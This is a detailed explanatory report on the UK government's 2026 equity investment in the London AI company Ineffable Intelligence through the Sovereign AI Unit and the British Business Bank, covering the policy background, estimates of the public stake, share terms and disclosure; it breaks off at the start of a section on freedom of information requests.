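# The UK government's investment in Ineffable Intelligence

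## The April 2026 investment and the parties to it

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company that wants to build artificial intelligence able to learn from its own experience, without first studying what humans have written. Its founder and chief executive, David Silver, previously led work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. On 27 April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion. Two British state bodies announced the same day that they were among the investors: the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, and the British Business Bank, an economic development bank.

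The British Business Bank said it invested $20 million, or about £14.8 million at the exchange rate used in UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round*. The Sovereign AI Unit also invested through the Sovereign AI Fund, which it uses to buy shares in companies, but kept the amount confidential. In the notes to its press release that day, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the UK government said that the fund typically invests £1–10 million, that every company's circumstances differ, and that individual figures are commercially sensitive. Private investors supplied the great majority of the round, and the bank contributed less than 2 per cent.

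### The company and its founder

Silver is a professor at University College London. He was part of DeepMind from its first day, according to *The Superlearner*, a statement by Index Ventures, one of the private investors. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward signal and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. He led the team that built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and then AlphaZero, its more general successor. He is a fellow of the Royal Society and holds the ACM Prize in Computing, a leading computer science award.

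The company describes its mission as making "first contact with superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. It hopes to do this by building what Silver calls a superlearner, a system that would discover knowledge for itself, from basic motor skills to new science. Most current AI companies start by training a model on enormous amounts of human text. Ineffable plans to skip that step. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the round, call this choice "genuinely contrarian" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

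Ineffable is one of the young laboratories that the trade press calls "neolabs", many of them founded by people who left DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Its team was still forming when the state invested. In September 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best humans. A fifth, Alexandre Laterre, had headed research at the London AI company InstaDeep. The sixth, Heather Gorham, came from one of Ineffable's investors.

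### The two public investors

The Sovereign AI Unit was then in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set it up in 2025 as part of the government's wider plan for AI. Its chair is James Wise, of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). The unit has £500 million. Besides money, it offers companies up to a million hours of processor time each on public supercomputers, visa decisions within a working day, ten free visas for research staff, and help with data and government contracts, according to the UK government's release for the unit's launch, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Sovereign AI (2026), the unit's announcement of the deal, names Ineffable among the companies it supports with computing and visas as well as capital.

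Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, presented the unit as a venture capital fund inside the state. In her launch speech (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026), she told founders that an investment committee would choose companies "free from political interference". The state's older practice was to give firms grants, which they do not repay. The fund instead buys part of a business and seeks a return for the taxpayer, as Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* explains. Wise said in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) that a company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success" before the unit will invest.

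The British Business Bank is older and much larger. The government set it up in November 2014 to help smaller businesses find finance, and owns all of it. Despite its name, it takes no deposits. By the end of March 2025, its core programmes were supporting £23 billion of finance to almost 64,000 businesses. Most of that finance has little to do with AI, but the bank had made nine AI investments in the twelve months before the Ineffable announcement, including in the self-driving company Wayve and the voice-assistant company PolyAI. The legal investor in Ineffable is the bank's wholly owned commercial subsidiary, British Patient Capital, which invests its own money and money it manages for others.

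The two bodies invested separately but worked on the deal together, and a single team from the law firm Ashurst advised them both. Wise had said at the unit's launch that it was already working "hand in glove" with the bank and that founders who later needed larger sums would have a "hotline" to the bank. In November 2026 both bodies also bought shares in Fractile, a chip designer with offices in London and Bristol. By then the government had broken up DSIT and moved responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

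### How a seed round works

A company a few months old has little to borrow against, so it raises money by selling shares. In a funding round, it creates new shares and sells them to investors for cash, which it spends, in this case mostly on researchers and computing power. Earlier shareholders normally receive none of this cash, and each owns a smaller percentage of the company because more shares now exist. Investors call this dilution. Investors get their money back only if they can later sell their shares, for instance when a larger company buys the business or when it lists on a stock exchange. Many start-ups never reach that point, and venture investors accept many losses in the hope of a few very large gains.

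Ineffable raised £814 million in its seed round, the largest in European history. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outsiders and is normally modest. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Ineffable's seed round also exceeded what other well-funded British AI companies have raised at later stages. Olix, a London chip company, raised $220 million in its Series A in 2026, one of the largest such rounds by a British technology company, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Fractile's Series C was worth a little over £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

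The price of the shares in a round implies a value for the whole company. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice by the company's own lawyers, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion. "Post-money" means that the figure includes the cash just raised, so the investors valued the company at $4 billion before their money arrived:

$5.1 billion − $1.1 billion = $4.0 billion

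If all the new money bought shares at the same price, the investors in the round together own about 22 per cent of the company ($1.1 billion ÷ $5.1 billion), and Silver, his staff and any earlier holders own the rest. The bank's $20 million bought well under 1 per cent. The $5.1 billion valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, which does not mean that anyone would pay that much for the entire company.

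One or two lead investors usually negotiate the price and main terms of a funding round with the founder. Others then buy shares in the same round, often on the same terms. This is called co-investment, and the government and the bank both used that word for their part in the deal. Each holds a minority of the shares, so neither can decide anything by its votes alone. Any further influence comes from rights written into the investment contracts, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or regular access to the accounts. Small investors in a large round tend to get few of these rights.

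### The private investors

Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the round. The bank also names as investors the chip maker Nvidia, Google, the venture firms Index Ventures, Evantic, Flying Fish and BOND, and the investment groups EQT and DST Global. It introduces these names with "including", so the list may not be complete. Few of the investors have said how much they paid. Quartz (2026) repeats a report by the news site The Next Web that Nvidia's venture arm contributed at least $250 million, which would be more than twelve times the bank's investment.

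Google is Silver's former employer, and its DeepMind laboratory competes with Ineffable for researchers. In July 2026, Google's cloud business also became a supplier of computing power to Ineffable.

Flying Fish, a Seattle firm, is at the other end of the scale, with less than $250 million under management. GeekWire reported that it made the first investment in Ineffable, about four months before the April announcement. Its partners had spent years holding dinners for AI researchers in London, and Gorham, then at the firm, approached Silver after reading a paper of his which argued that AI was running short of useful human data. In the April round, Flying Fish made its largest investment ever and set up a separate fund to pay for much of it.

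These investors backed Ineffable because of its plan and Silver's reputation. Index Ventures calls the deal "the ultimate people bet", and Frank Chang, the managing director of Flying Fish, told GeekWire that he was most impressed by Silver, who has said he will give whatever he makes from his shares to charity. The public investors gave similar reasons. Charlotte Lawrence, who runs direct investments at the British Business Bank, called Silver "a generational talent", and Josephine Kant, the unit's head of ventures, said that very few founders could credibly attempt a superlearner.

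### From incorporation to announcement

Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, registered the company in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after formally leaving DeepMind. A month later Rose ceased to be a "person with significant control", the British companies register's term for anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes or has comparable influence. He left the board in July. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose had helped get the company running before becoming an adviser, and that Silver does not regard him as a cofounder.

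The government launched the Sovereign AI Unit on 16 April 2026 and announced the Ineffable deal eleven days later. In her speech at the launch, Kendall said the unit had already made two direct investments, the first in Callosum and the second a "very exciting" one still to be announced. The release of 27 April described Ineffable as the second. The unit had therefore picked Ineffable before the launch, when the company was at most five months old and Silver had been a director for about three. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a page that republishes data from the companies register, lists new share issues on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026, the last of them after the announcement, but does not name the buyers.

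Callosum, the unit's first investment, is a London company that writes software to make different kinds of computer chip work together. By the government's count, the unit had backed eight companies, including Ineffable, but had bought shares only in Callosum and Ineffable. The other six (Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey) received time on the AI Research Resource, the national network of public AI supercomputers. In return, several gave the unit a right of first refusal, a contractual right to be offered an investment before others. By 30 July the unit had bought shares in five companies and was supporting eleven in all.

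### What the government said it wanted

Three aims appear in the release of 27 April. The most concrete is that Ineffable should build its technology, hire its team and expand its operations from the UK. George Mills, an investment director at the British Business Bank, put this a little more strongly, saying that the bank backs strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK". The unit described Ineffable as "built and anchored in the UK". Neither press release mentions any commitment by the company to stay there.

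Kendall gave the second aim when she said the investment underlined the government's determination that Britain "isn't just an AI taker but an AI maker". A taker uses systems that other countries develop and control. In her launch speech, she had said that a country that makes AI has greater control over the technology and gets more of the benefit. This aim concerns the whole country, so one company can contribute only part of it.

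The third aim is to let ambitious founders stay in Britain. Kant said that the unit's job was to make sure that people with Silver's level of ambition "never have to choose between it and their home". Kendall had used almost the same words on 16 April. The aim reflects a familiar worry in British technology policy that founders who want to build very large companies have to go abroad, usually to the United States, to raise the money.

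Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Silver was working in Britain "backed by the full support of the British state". But the bank ended its release on the same deal by stating that the transaction does not "constitute or imply any endorsement, warranty or recommendation" of Ineffable or its products by the UK government, the bank or its subsidiaries. Such notices are common in finance, and this one is probably meant to stop other investors or customers from treating the state's purchase as a guarantee. Even so, it means that the state has bought shares in Ineffable without vouching for the company's technology.

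## The industrial policy behind the investment

Industrial policy is government action that favours particular industries, technologies or companies to change what a country's economy produces. A tax cut for all companies does not count, because it leaves the choice of industry to the market. Supporters argue that private investors neglect some valuable activities, such as research that also benefits other firms, or production that a country needs for its security. Critics answer that officials are no better than investors at predicting what will succeed, and that companies will lobby for favours. The British state went further than supporting an industry when it chose to invest in Ineffable, a very young company.

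### Grants, infrastructure, contracts and shares

The UK supports AI in four main ways, one of which is grants. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, gives most of its support as grants and has a budget of £9.22 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Grants suit work that has no customer yet, but if the recipient later becomes a valuable company, the state receives only ordinary taxes from it.

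The state can also provide infrastructure that many companies and researchers share. The AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and in January 2025 the government promised to expand the network's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. It also began to create AI Growth Zones, where data centre developers get help with planning approval and better access to electricity. Private companies pay for most of what is built there. In the South Wales zone, ministers expected £10 billion of investment and offered up to £5 million of public money for skills and local businesses' use of AI.

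With procurement, the state becomes a customer. On 31 August 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, opened the first four competitions of the £100 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. Companies compete to build AI systems that would:

- automate work and coordinate care in the National Health Service;
- make AI computing more efficient;
- connect data and advanced AI across defence systems;
- test the security of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own.

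Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger ones. The scheme can therefore pay winners in advance, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). In April, DSIT had outlined likely terms of up to £5 million per project over 12 to 24 months and £96 million in total, with contracts running until March 2030, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). A company would own what it invents and could sell it to anyone, while the government would keep a right to use it.

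Ministers had announced a related "advance market commitment" for computer chips in November 2025. Under such a commitment, a buyer agrees to purchase a product before it exists, which gives the maker and its investors some assurance of demand. The government offered to spend up to £100 million as "first customer" for British start-ups that design AI hardware, subject to further checks.

Equity, the purchase of shares, is the only one of the four that gives the state a claim on a company's future value. It also suited Ineffable because the company had no product for a department to buy in April 2026, and the procurement scheme is for technology that is past early research.

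### Why ministers added equity

The case for buying shares goes back to Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Within days of the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government commissioned him to write a national AI plan, which became the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford conceded that nobody could know what AI would look like in ten years, but he judged that experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue, and that underinvesting was much riskier than overinvesting. He argued that even if progress slowed, the country would still benefit from the computers and skills it had paid for.

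Clifford also wanted frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, to be developed in the UK, and wanted the country to get as much "economic upside" and influence from it as possible, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the plan. Ministers agreed. In their response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), they warned that a few companies would have "outsized global influence" and said the UK had a window of opportunity to secure a stake. Starmer wrote in the foreword that some countries would export AI breakthroughs and others would have to import them.

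Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, made the argument in more political terms in March 2026. According to the advance text in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, she rejected leaving AI to other countries, "whose values may differ from ours", or to the market alone, which would let "a super-wealthy few" decide who bears the risks and who gets the rewards. Public shareholding is one answer to the worry about the market, since some of the profit then goes to taxpayers. James Wise, chair of the Sovereign AI Unit, had said in November 2025 that the fund aimed to make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer".

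The government's small shareholding serves Clifford's goal of financial upside better than his goal of influence. Even a tiny stake rises in value with the company, so a fund that buys small stakes can still earn a good return, but it gains little influence over the companies.

### From the Action Plan to the fund

Clifford's last recommendation, number 50, was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI. It should have the power to work with private companies and a "clear mandate of maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*. Clifford used "stake" broadly. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, besides investing in companies, the unit was to find sites for computing and package publicly owned data for them to use. It could also form joint ventures and spin out new companies.

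The government published its response on the same day, 13 January 2025, and agreed to create "a new function" to support "national champions at the frontier of AI". A national champion is a domestic company that a government backs in the hope that it can compete worldwide. Ministers named four ways to help such companies:

- use of the AI Growth Zones;
- access to valuable public data;
- support in bringing talented researchers to the UK;
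- introductions to the national security services.

The list did not mention equity, although the word "including" left room for it. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government compared the new team on speed with the Vaccines Task Force, which secured Covid-19 vaccines for Britain in 2020. The response set no budget for the team and promised details by spring 2025.

In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, Reeves allocated £2 billion to AI for 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine's *Spending review £2bn AI action plan*. The money would help fund the twentyfold expansion of public computing, new university courses and fellowships, and a fund to help the public sector adopt AI. The government could therefore carry out much of the Action Plan by spending on infrastructure and skills, without owning part of any company.

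The Modern Industrial Strategy followed in the same month. It set out a ten-year plan for eight sectors that the government considered most likely to grow, including defence, life sciences and financial services. AI belongs to the "digital and technologies" sector, so the strategy made AI policy part of a wider economic programme. Ministers later announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing. Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK's position as AI world leader* reported that they presented the money as a central part of that programme, intended to anchor leading companies in Britain. Anchoring means keeping a company's headquarters, staff, research and economic returns in the country as it grows.

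In November 2025, a week before the Budget, the government gave the unit a chair, funding and a clear role as an investor. *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025) put the unit's budget at "almost £500 million" and said the unit should become "the go-to fund" for promising British AI companies. The same package included the chip purchases already described, a process for spending up to £250 million on computing for researchers and start-ups, and up to £137 million for AI in science, beginning with research on new drugs.

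The fund launched on 16 April 2026, fifteen months after Clifford's recommendation. By then the government had settled the practical details of its offer. In her speech, Liz Kendall argued that a state fund should work differently from the rest of the state, where it can take a year to pass a law and too many departments pass decisions to one another. She promised "the speed of venture with the strength of the nation state", with experienced investors in charge. Horton (2026), in *UK launches £500m 'Sovereign AI' fund to scale homegrown tech champions*, called the launch a shift from fragmented support to long-term, strategic backing.

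Experienced investors hired by the fund may have other interests. Wise remains a partner at Balderton Capital while he chairs the fund, according to TechRound's *UK government launch Sovereign AI Unit*. Balderton is not among the named investors in Ineffable. But a London venture firm will often look at the same companies as the fund, so the fund needs strict rules on when its chair must stand aside.

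### What the £500 million covers

The £500 million is a maximum. The Action Plan's *One Year On* report, published in January 2026, described it as "up to £500 million" to "invest in and support" AI companies. The amount available for equity may be smaller, because the unit also offers research support and grants, according to TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund*. The fund is part of the £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

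The fund usually invests £1–10 million per company, so £500 million could pay for at least 50 investments if all of it went on shares. The fund could instead make fewer investments and keep some money to buy more shares in its best companies later, which would limit the dilution of its stakes.

Ineffable is the fund's investment in foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI systems that developers adapt to many uses. The label fits Ineffable's ambition better than its method, because companies usually build such models from human text, which Ineffable plans not to use. The investment therefore gives the government a stake in an alternative to the systems American companies lead in.

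### The British Business Bank's separate mandate

The British Business Bank has a broader job than the Sovereign AI Unit. It serves smaller businesses in every industry and aims to help innovative ones "start up, scale up and stay in the UK", as the Cabinet Office puts it. For most of its history it has supported companies indirectly, by guaranteeing loans from commercial lenders and investing in private venture funds, whose managers choose which companies to back. This spreads public money widely and keeps officials out of decisions about individual companies.

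With direct equity, by contrast, the bank itself chooses the company and negotiates the purchase. The bank has been making more of these investments in AI, including in Wayve and PolyAI. Both companies were well established and already had large private backers or customers. The carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis support Wayve, and Kendall chose Wayve's premises for the unit's launch. Ineffable was a riskier choice because it was only a few months old and had no product.

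Other deals in 2026 were much larger. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves referred to the bank's largest direct investment so far, in the quantum computer maker Oxford Quantum Circuits. She also announced £150 million for a deep-technology fund run by the investment firm Playground, to help AI hardware companies grow. The bank was to be a cornerstone investor, committing a large sum early to encourage others to join. Its £150 million commitment is about ten times what it put into Ineffable.

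The two public bodies had different reasons to buy shares in Ineffable. The unit wants Britain to have strategically important AI companies. The bank wants promising companies in any field to find enough capital, and it invests in AI partly because so many of them now work in that field. A company such as Ineffable can meet both aims, while a profitable company with little strategic value would meet only the bank's.

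### The companies that followed

The fund's third investment, announced by 20 May 2026, was in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines. Isomorphic began in 2021 as an offshoot of Google DeepMind, so the fund had backed two companies in a row with roots in Silver's old laboratory. The fund next invested in CuspAI, which uses AI to search for new materials.

The fund then turned to hardware. In June 2026 the government had announced a £1.1 billion package for AI hardware, which *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) described as an attempt to make Britain a global power in the field. On 30 July the fund joined an investment round of at least $100 million in Olix, which designs chips for running trained AI models. The government justified the investment by arguing that if AI chip sales reach a trillion dollars a year in the early 2030s, a British share of 5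 per cent would bring in $50 billion. That share is an aspiration, since British companies would have to win it from much larger rivals such as Nvidia.

On 11 November the fund and the bank invested together again, in the chip designer Fractile's Series C round of more than £500 million. The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion, compared with about £3.8 billion for Ineffable in April. Lightspeed, one of the two firms that led Ineffable's round, also invested, as did CapitalG, an investment arm of Google's parent company.

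Agon, a defence company with offices in London and Berlin, followed on 23 November. It is building a "virtual battlefield", a simulation for training and testing military AI more cheaply than in the field. Sovereign AI invested alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, another state investor in technologies with both military and civilian uses. The round raised $70 million and valued the company at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). An investment at the top of Sovereign AI's usual range would be almost a fifth of that round, but only about 1 per cent of Ineffable's.

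The fund has invested in seven companies, including Callosum and Ineffable. Three work on chips or software for running them, two apply AI to scientific discovery, and one works in defence. Ineffable is the only one that aims to build a general-purpose intelligence. The fund has mostly chosen narrower technologies, whose customers are easier to identify.

The fund also tends to invest in companies that private investors already want. Olix, Fractile and Ineffable had each reached a valuation above $1 billion by the time the fund announced its support, and Fractile's Series C was well past the early stage at which the government says the fund invests. Investing beside experienced private firms lets the state rely partly on their judgement and makes a quick total loss less likely, but the companies that attract the most private money have the least need for public money.

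The government's reasons for investing have changed as well. In April, ministers spoke mainly of scientific discovery and of enabling founders to stay in Britain. By November they were stressing industrial renewal, highly skilled jobs and less dependence on foreign technology. The reasons changed partly because a chip designer can promise more for a country's supply chains than a research laboratory can, and partly because Britain had a new government by November.

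### Who runs the unit after the abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. The government divided the department's work among three others, according to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI. The business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, took over science and innovation. The culture department took over digital government and telecoms. The fact sheet did not name the Sovereign AI Unit.

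In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, asked whether the unit could keep up its momentum during a reorganisation, which he said takes about twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said the unit would move to the business department. But the business magazine Raconteur reported that that department would share governance of the fund with the Cabinet Office. In early August, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, said the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed", according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

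Louise Haigh, the senior Cabinet Office minister, replied to Onwurah's committee in a letter dated 8 September, co-signed by the business and culture secretaries, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). The ministers gave the business department AI growth, investment and infrastructure, semiconductors, quantum computing and robotics, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). Overall AI strategy stayed with the Cabinet Office. The ministers admitted that they had not yet assigned a few policy areas to a department and expected to do so by the end of the month (MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026).

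The letter indirectly supports Anderson's answer, since a fund that buys shares in AI companies belongs most naturally with AI investment. The fund's press releases seem to point the other way, because the Cabinet Office has published the announcements about Olix, Fractile and Agon since July, twice jointly with the business department. But the name on a press release is weak evidence of who manages a team, especially as Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now serves in both departments.

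Most likely, the unit belongs to the business department, while the Cabinet Office sets the wider strategy and leads the publicity. If so, the unit now sits in the department that the government has told to build closer links with the British Business Bank. That department also took over the Investment Security Unit, which reviews takeovers for national security risks.

Many people in the field opposed the reorganisation. Clifford called it "a big mistake". Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital services. Narayan instead has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which runs those services. Dunlop also warned that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity.

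Burnham's government replied that technology would have more effect inside the departments responsible for the economy, and Reynolds said the change brought technology closer to industrial policy. Narayan also became the first AI minister with a seat at cabinet meetings. The Cabinet Office announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that Burnham had set up an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to lead strategy from the centre of government.

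The unit's record partly supports the government's side. The unit announced its investment in Olix about a week after the fact sheet appeared and completed two more investments in November. These deals do not show whether it lost staff or time, but the year-long standstill that Tarassenko feared did not happen.

### New money in the October 2026 Budget

Healey presented his first Budget on 28 October 2026 and argued that AI shows the need for government action more plainly than any other field (Koopman, *Budget 2026*). The Treasury had announced much of the AI spending four days earlier in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package included £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund (Ingham, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, 2026), and Koopman gives the same figure for the Budget itself. This was less than a tenth of the package's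 total of more than £700 million. The AI Security Institute got £120 million, and a programme against biological threats got £165 million.

A month later, in its release on Agon, the Cabinet Office said the chancellor had announced an additional £140 million for the fund at the Budget, along with a new focus on "Physical and Industrial AI", which would include robots and factory systems. That is £80 million more than the Treasury's figure of £60 million. The larger figure may include money for the new focus or cover a longer period, but both explanations are guesses. The £60 million is safer to use because it comes from the Treasury's own package and matches the reporting on Budget day. It would bring the fund from its original £500 million to £560 million, while the Cabinet Office's figure would bring it to £640 million.

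## How large the public stake is and what has been disclosed

The British state almost certainly owns less than 1 per cent of Ineffable. The British Business Bank has published what it paid, so anyone can work out its share. The Sovereign AI Fund has not, but the usual limits on its investments allow a reasonable estimate.

### Working out the stake

The bank's $20 million made up about 1.8 per cent of the money raised ($20 million ÷ $1.1 billion). Its share of the company is much smaller, because the company's value includes far more than the new money:

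$20 million ÷ $5.1 billion = 0.39 per cent

This calculation uses the $5.1 billion post-money valuation that Cooley published. If that had been the value before the investment, the bank would own 0.32 per cent.

The taxpayer's share of the British Business Bank's holding could be smaller still. British Patient Capital, the subsidiary that made the investment, also manages money for outside investors, and the bank does not specify whose money the subsidiary used.

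The government says the fund typically invests £1–10 million. Sovereign AI's website gives the same range in its main text but £1–20 million in its description for search engines. Boardwave (2026), a briefing by a network for software executives, also gives £20 million as the upper limit. Both limits may be right, since the website offers up to £10 million for "early-stage" companies and the higher limit may apply to more mature ones. The table converts pounds at $1.35, the rate Global Government Forum used in May 2026.

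| If the fund invested | In dollars | Fund's share | Fund and bank together |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | $1.35 million | 0.03% | 0.42% |
| £10 million | $13.5 million | 0.26% | 0.66% |
| £20 million | $27 million | 0.53% | 0.92% |

These shares are inferences from the fund's stated limits, and the fund could have made an exception for Ineffable. The fund would have had to invest about £23 million to bring the total public stake to 1 per cent.

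Ineffable was expensive for a fund of this size. An investment of £10 million would buy 3 per cent of the defence company Agon at the $450 million valuation the Cabinet Office gave for it, about eleven times the share it would buy in Ineffable.

These figures exclude the computing time and visas that the state also provides. Sovereign AI did not announce how many hours of computing time Ineffable will receive.

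### Dilution and the possible return

The state's percentage will fall if Ineffable sells more shares, which a company that needs so much computing power will probably do. Suppose it holds two more rounds, and in each the new shares make up 20 per cent of the total afterwards. If the bank buys none of them, it keeps four fifths of its percentage each time:

0.39 per cent × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.25 per cent

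If Ineffable were then worth $50 billion, the bank's shares would be worth about $125 million. That is just over six times what the bank paid, although the company's value would have risen almost tenfold. After the same two rounds, Ineffable would have to be worth about $8 billion for the bank's shares to be worth the original $20 million.

If the fund had invested £10 million, its shares would be worth about $85 million, or £63 million. This would be an excellent return on one investment, but only about an eighth of the fund's original £500 million. For this stake to repay the £500 million, Ineffable would have to be worth about $400 billion after the two rounds. The stake could therefore help the fund make a profit, but it would bring the Treasury little even if Ineffable became one of Britain's largest companies.

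### What the state would receive in a sale

How much each shareholder gets from a sale depends on the terms of their shares as well as the price. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. When the company is sold or closed, these investors can take back what they paid before the founders and staff receive anything. In the standard version, each investor takes either its money back or its percentage of the sale price, whichever is larger.

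If a buyer had paid $1 billion for Ineffable straight after the round, the price would have been less than the $1.1 billion the round's investors had just put in. With a standard preference, those investors would have received the whole $1 billion, divided in proportion to what they had paid. The bank would have received 1.8 per cent, about $18 million, and Silver and his staff would have received nothing. Without a preference, all shareholders would have divided the price according to their stakes, and the bank would have received about $4 million for its 0.39 per cent.

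| Sale price | Bank receives with a preference | Bank receives without one |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $18 million | $4 million |
| $3 billion | $20 million | $12 million |
| $10 billion | $39 million | $39 million |

The example is artificial, because the company would still have held most of the $1.1 billion in cash and would have been very unlikely to sell itself for less. It also ignores debts and any preference that earlier investors may have. But it shows that the preference protects the bank only if the company sells for less than $5.1 billion, because above that price the bank would get more by taking its percentage. The preference gives no protection if the company spends all its money on research and has nothing left that anyone wants to buy.

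Neither the two public investors nor Ineffable announced the terms of the shares. The fund promises on its website to "match" the terms of private venture investors. Firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed normally insist on a liquidation preference, so the state probably has one too if it bought the same class of shares.

### The state's rights as a shareholder

British company law gives a very small shareholder only basic protection. All shareholders are entitled to the annual accounts and can go to court if the company's conduct unfairly harms their interests. Demanding a general meeting requires 5 per cent of the votes, far more than the state has. Stronger rights must come from the company's articles of association (its public rulebook) or from a private agreement between the shareholders.

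Investors commonly negotiate four such rights, and little is known about any of them in this case:

- **A board seat.** CorpSignals, in a copy of the register from about May 2026, lists only two directors. They match Silver and Geordie Rose, whose appointments Kahn reported from the same register. Shortly after the round, then, neither the state nor the lead investors had a director on the board. They may have had observers, who attend meetings without a vote and do not appear on the register.
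- **Information rights.** These entitle an investor to budgets and regular financial reports. The two public bodies have not said whether they have them, though both need some information to value their shares.
- **The right to invest again.** An investor with this right can buy enough of each new round to keep its percentage. If Ineffable raised another $2 billion, the bank would need about $7.8 million to stay at 0.39 per cent. The law firm Travers Smith says the fund can ask for a right of first refusal over a company's next round in exchange for its support. The government has announced such rights over several other companies, but not over Ineffable.
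- **Vetoes.** Investors may be able to block a sale, a new class of shares or a change to the articles. A holder of less than 1 per cent rarely gets a veto of its own and usually votes with others who own the same class of shares.

Silver's own holding also limits what the state can do. CorpSignals lists one owner, evidently Silver, with more than 75 per cent, but does not specify whether this means shares or votes. In Britain, 75 per cent of the votes is enough to change a company's articles, unless other shareholders have special protection. The entry dates from January, before the April announcement, so it may be out of date. The new investors own about 22 per cent, so if Silver still had more than 75 per cent of the shares, all other shareholders would have less than 3 per cent between them. He probably owns somewhat less now but is still likely to control the company.

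### What the company's filings can reveal

Filings at Companies House, the British companies register, may eventually reveal what the government has withheld. When a company issues shares, it files a statement giving the number of shares in each class, the rights each class carries and the price of the new shares. Ineffable filed three in spring 2026. The first two are three pages long and the third, from 8 May, is eight, possibly because the company had created new classes and had to describe their rights. FutureSearch's *Will Ineffable Intelligence still be headquartered in the United Kingdom* mentions another filing on 25 November that renamed a class of shares, but it is weak evidence because it is a machine-written forecast and wrongly describes the unit as investing through the bank.

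None of these forms lists the buyers. The confirmation statement, which every company must file at least once a year, should list the shareholders and how many shares each one holds. Ineffable was incorporated on 19 November 2025, so its first statement was due by 2 December 2026. Multiplying the number of shares the state holds by the price in the earlier filing would give the amount the state invested, unless another company holds the shares on its behalf.

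The fund's shares would probably appear under British Technology Investments Ltd. Narayan said in a written answer of 22 May that the fund would buy shares through this government-owned company, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The company's own accounts will come later, as they run to 31 March and are due nine months after that, according to Companies House's *British Technology Investments Limited*. On that schedule, the first accounts to include a purchase made in April or May 2026 are due by 31 December 2027, and they may give only a total for all the fund's investments.

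### What freedom of information requests have produced

The UK government withheld the amount of its investment as commercially sensitive, saying it was acting "like most venture capital funds". Unlike a private fund, a public body has to answer freedom of information requests.

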